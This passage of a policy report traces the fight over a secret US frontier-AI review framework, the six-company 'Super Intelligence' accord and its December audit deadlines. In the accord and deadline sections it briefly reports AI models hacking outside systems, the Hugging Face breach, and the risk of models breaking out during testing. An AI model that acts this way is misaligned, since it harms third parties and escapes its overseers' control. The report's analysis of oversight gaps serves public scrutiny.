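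To answer the questions in its declarations, Protect Democracy also needs the definition of a covered model, the procedure after 30 days and the way officials choose partners. It would probably have to defeat the classification claim to get these. Bot Mutiny had found no ruling on any of these arguments by 6 November.

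## September to December 2026: calls for publication and a new accord

Eight days after Protect Democracy sued for the framework, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish it, but he did not. Later that month the administration announced a separate agreement with six AI companies, and Trump posted its text online.

### The September coalition

Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, organised the letter of 9 September. Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group linked to the billionaire Charles Koch, signed it, as did the consumer group Public Citizen. The R Street Institute, which employs Adam Thierer, and the Center for American Progress, which employs Adam Conner, also signed. Both men had called the scheme de facto licensing.

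The coalition leaned left, and Gold names only Americans for Prosperity and R Street as conservative-leaning. Those two groups usually oppose new regulation, so their signatures show that people can want the rules published without wanting more regulation.

The signatories accepted that officials might have to withhold parts of the framework for confidentiality or national security, but said the government must still disclose its "standards, requirements, structure, and operational details". The Next Web complains that the coalition does not address the argument that publication would help adversaries. That is a little unfair, since the letter accepts some secrecy, although it doesn't say which parts could stay secret. "Standards" might mean the loose definition of a covered model or the score on the classified test, which even Protect Democracy had left out of its request.

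The letter also argues that Congress needs the full text because it is writing its own rules for frontier AI. The organisers sent copies of the letter to the party leaders in both chambers. The argument is sensible, since lawmakers who haven't seen the framework could easily duplicate or contradict it. But officials could show Congress the text privately, so this is a weaker case for publication.

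In the organisers' press release, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework*, Rocco overstates the framework's role by calling it "the only federal check" on AI models before deployment. CAISI was already testing models under voluntary agreements before the June order.

The White House is not known to have replied publicly to the calls for publication. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the administration still had not released the framework, 40 days after the order's deadline. On 6 October, Gold reported in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) that two Democratic senators had written to officials about the industry's influence on the document. The closest the administration came to answering was on 30 October, when ONCD refused in the lawsuit to release any part of the text.

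The Next Web predicted that "litigation, not letters" would produce documents. So far the lawsuit has produced more than the letters have, namely an index and some heavily redacted pages.

### Bills to put review into law

A statute could fix problems that publication alone would not. In July the Congressional Research Service warned that major developers could decline a voluntary review. Congress could make the review compulsory. A statute would also stop officials from rewriting the framework whenever they like, because any change would take another vote. Five Democratic senators had written in August that a rigorous review process "requires a statutory framework", MeriTalk reported.

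*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had a draft of the Great American AI Act ready the week Trump signed the June order. Trahan also co-sponsored the bipartisan FRONTIER Act and wants a civilian agency to handle AI governance. The framework reportedly has no process for telling the public about incidents, a gap the AI Incident Reporting Act addresses.

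Congress had not made review mandatory by early December. Any bill that has not passed when the current two-year Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Putting review into law would not automatically make it public. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal legislation in the same week as the Obernolte-Trahan draft. Khan writes that the blueprint proposes a "reverse federalism" that would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. California's SB 53, one such law, requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks. A national version would give the public more information about what companies do, but it wouldn't reveal how the government reviews their models unless Congress also required that disclosure.

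The choice of agency also matters because military and foreign affairs functions are exempt from the usual duty to publish draft regulations for comment. If Congress gave the review to the NSA, officials could try to use that exemption. That would be harder if CAISI ran the review, which is a practical reason for Trahan's preference. Congress would still need to specify what CAISI must publish, given the June pause in its public reports.

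On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups went beyond calls for publication and asked the Senate's leaders to ensure that the government set mandatory safety standards, independent auditors examined advanced models, and states remained free to go further than federal law. They described companies' recent voluntary commitments as a step forward that reached "only as far as tech companies will allow".

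Americans for Prosperity did not sign that letter. Members of the September coalition had agreed that the public should see the existing rules but disagreed about how much regulation there should be. A bill that only required publication might therefore attract Republicans who would oppose mandatory review. Sponsors will need some of them, because most bills require 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

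### The order and accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order and announced an agreement with AI companies. The order and the agreement both use the phrase "super intelligence", but they do different things.

The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) says the order replaces the federal government's term "Artificial Intelligence". Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that agencies are to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications. Researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, so the new usage could mislead readers about what a government document covers. The White House published *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) the same day as the order.

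OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The first five had attended the August briefing on the framework, but no report placed xAI, which belongs to SpaceX, at the briefing. Microsoft had also attended but did not sign the accord.

The companies promised four layers of protection, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* lists as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, also describes a voluntary agreement about what happens inside the companies. Neither account mentions government testers or early access to models.

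Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". In Basu's blunter summary, the terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves Congress and the administration free to impose stricter rules.

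The same day, Basu notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report weakened the case for self-policing. Outside auditors might have caught the problem, but that would have helped only if executives had to act on their findings.

Publishing the accord gave outsiders some leverage. Customers, investors and reporters know what the six companies promised and can ask whether they have done it. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against companies that deceive customers, and breaking a public promise sometimes counts as deception.

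### The December deadlines

The accord set no dates, but a White House task force set them on 3 December, after meeting the six companies. The task force, which the government calls the Super Intelligence Force, had adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies.

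Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company agreed to do.

| What each company agreed to do | Due |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
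| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The controls address the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face breach. They are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They could do more to prevent such a breach than the framework's review, which might start too late to stop a model from breaking out during internal testing.

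Stan points out that the audit commitment sets no date by which auditors must finish their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December, meet its deadline and have no findings for a year. Neither account mentions a duty to publish the findings or give them to the government, or any standard for choosing an auditor.

Companies already hire and pay their own financial auditors, so doing the same for AI audits isn't disqualifying in itself. But companies listed on US stock exchanges must publish audited accounts, and a federal regulator inspects the firms that audit them. No federal regulator inspects AI auditors under the accord, and a company unhappy with a report could apparently keep it private and hire another auditor next time.

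The board deadline is softer still, since the companies need only "aim" to meet it. Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. But the dates make failure easier to spot, because on 1 January anyone can ask the six companies to name their auditors, and a refusal would suggest a missed deadline.

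The White House published the detailed list of company commitments on X on the evening of the meeting, four months after refusing to release the procedure its own officials would follow. Publishing the list carried less risk, because it contains nothing about government tests or where officials keep a model. But most of the framework's procedures would be similarly harmless to publish, and officials have not explained why they treated the two documents differently.

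### Whether the accord replaced the framework

The August framework most likely remains in force. It is based on the June order, and an agreement with companies cannot revoke a president's order. The September order could have revoked the June order, but the official summary and the press accounts describe only a change in terminology.

The framework sets the terms for government access to a model before release, while the accord covers companies' own controls. A developer could comply with both by giving officials access to a model for 30 days and hiring an auditor to watch its internal testing, or it could sign the accord without ever submitting a model.

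| Document | Is the text public? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| June order | Yes | Calls for a classified test and a voluntary framework |
| August framework | No | Sets terms for early government access to models |
| September order | Yes | Changes the government's term for AI |
| September accord | Yes, on Trump's Truth Social account | Commits six companies to internal controls, audits and board oversight |
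| December deadlines | Yes, on X | Set dates for the accord's commitments |

Two weeks after the accord, Conner (2026) still treated the framework as current in *The Many Open Questions* and complained that the administration had not released it. ONCD's refusal letter followed on 30 October. These are good signs that the accord did not formally replace the framework, but they don't show how much officials still use it. Officials could have revised it or quietly dropped parts, and outsiders have no text to compare with current practice.

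As of early December 2026, no full or partial release of the framework is known. ONCD's letter is the latest direct evidence of the framework's status.

### What the new Congress could do

Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January 2027. Until then, they can send letters, but officials don't have to answer them. Five senators wrote about the framework in August, and two were still asking about it in October. Once in the majority, Democrats will choose the committee chairs, decide which hearings to hold and be able to subpoena documents or testimony.

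A hearing would be the easiest step. Sean Cairncross, whose office ran the August briefing, holds a post that requires Senate confirmation. Officials in such posts routinely testify, while the president's personal advisers often refuse. A committee could ask Cairncross what happens when the 30 days run out and who can settle a dispute between reviewers. Clear answers would give companies much of what they need, even if the framework's text stayed secret. If he said the answers were classified, the committee could continue in a closed session, since members of Congress don't need security clearances.

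The FOIA exemptions that ONCD has claimed would not apply to a congressional subpoena for the framework, because the Act gives agencies no authority to withhold information from Congress. The administration would have to negotiate or claim executive privilege, the president's power to keep some executive branch communications confidential. That claim would face some of the same difficulties as in the lawsuit, because officials showed the finished document to companies.

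Enforcing a subpoena can take years. In October 2011 a House committee subpoenaed Justice Department records about Operation Fast and Furious, a botched gun-trafficking investigation. President Obama claimed executive privilege, and a judge was still ordering the department to hand over records in January 2016. The judge ruled for the committee partly because the department had already revealed the substance of those records in a public report. The White House has revealed the framework only to selected companies, so the precedent helps Congress but is not decisive.

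A committee could also seek records from the companies. They have no copy of the final framework, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google edited a draft in July and may have kept it. Developers also received the government's messages about which trusted partners could have early access. Comparing the draft with the companies' edits would help answer the question senators asked in October about industry influence, and getting the records this way might be quicker than suing ONCD.

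The administration could try to block this as well. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for FBI letters asking the company to help with national security wiretaps. The Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from complying, and the appeals court in Washington pressed Congress and the executive branch to negotiate. A company that depends on the government's goodwill might prefer to wait for such a case to end before handing anything over.

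Giving Congress the text would not necessarily make it public. A committee can print the framework in a hearing record if it is unclassified, but members face restrictions on disclosing it if it is properly classified. The intelligence committees can vote to release classified information, though the president can object and the full chamber can then decide. The House Intelligence Committee used this procedure in 2018 for a memo about FBI surveillance. Trump supported that release but would presumably oppose this one.

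Congress could instead order publication by law. In 2023 it unanimously passed an act requiring the declassification of information about possible links between a Wuhan laboratory and the origins of Covid-19, and President Biden signed it. In November 2025 Trump signed a similar law about the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein, after first opposing it. The department missed the 30-day deadline for releasing them all. Both bills had overwhelming bipartisan support. Publication of the AI framework also has supporters on the left and right, but it has drawn far less public attention than either of those issues.

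The most likely early result is that committee members get to read the framework in private. The administration could allow this without conceding that the public has a right to the text, and Democrats could use what they read to write a bill. Companies that weren't in the August briefing would still have to wait for the committee, the court or the White House to publish something.
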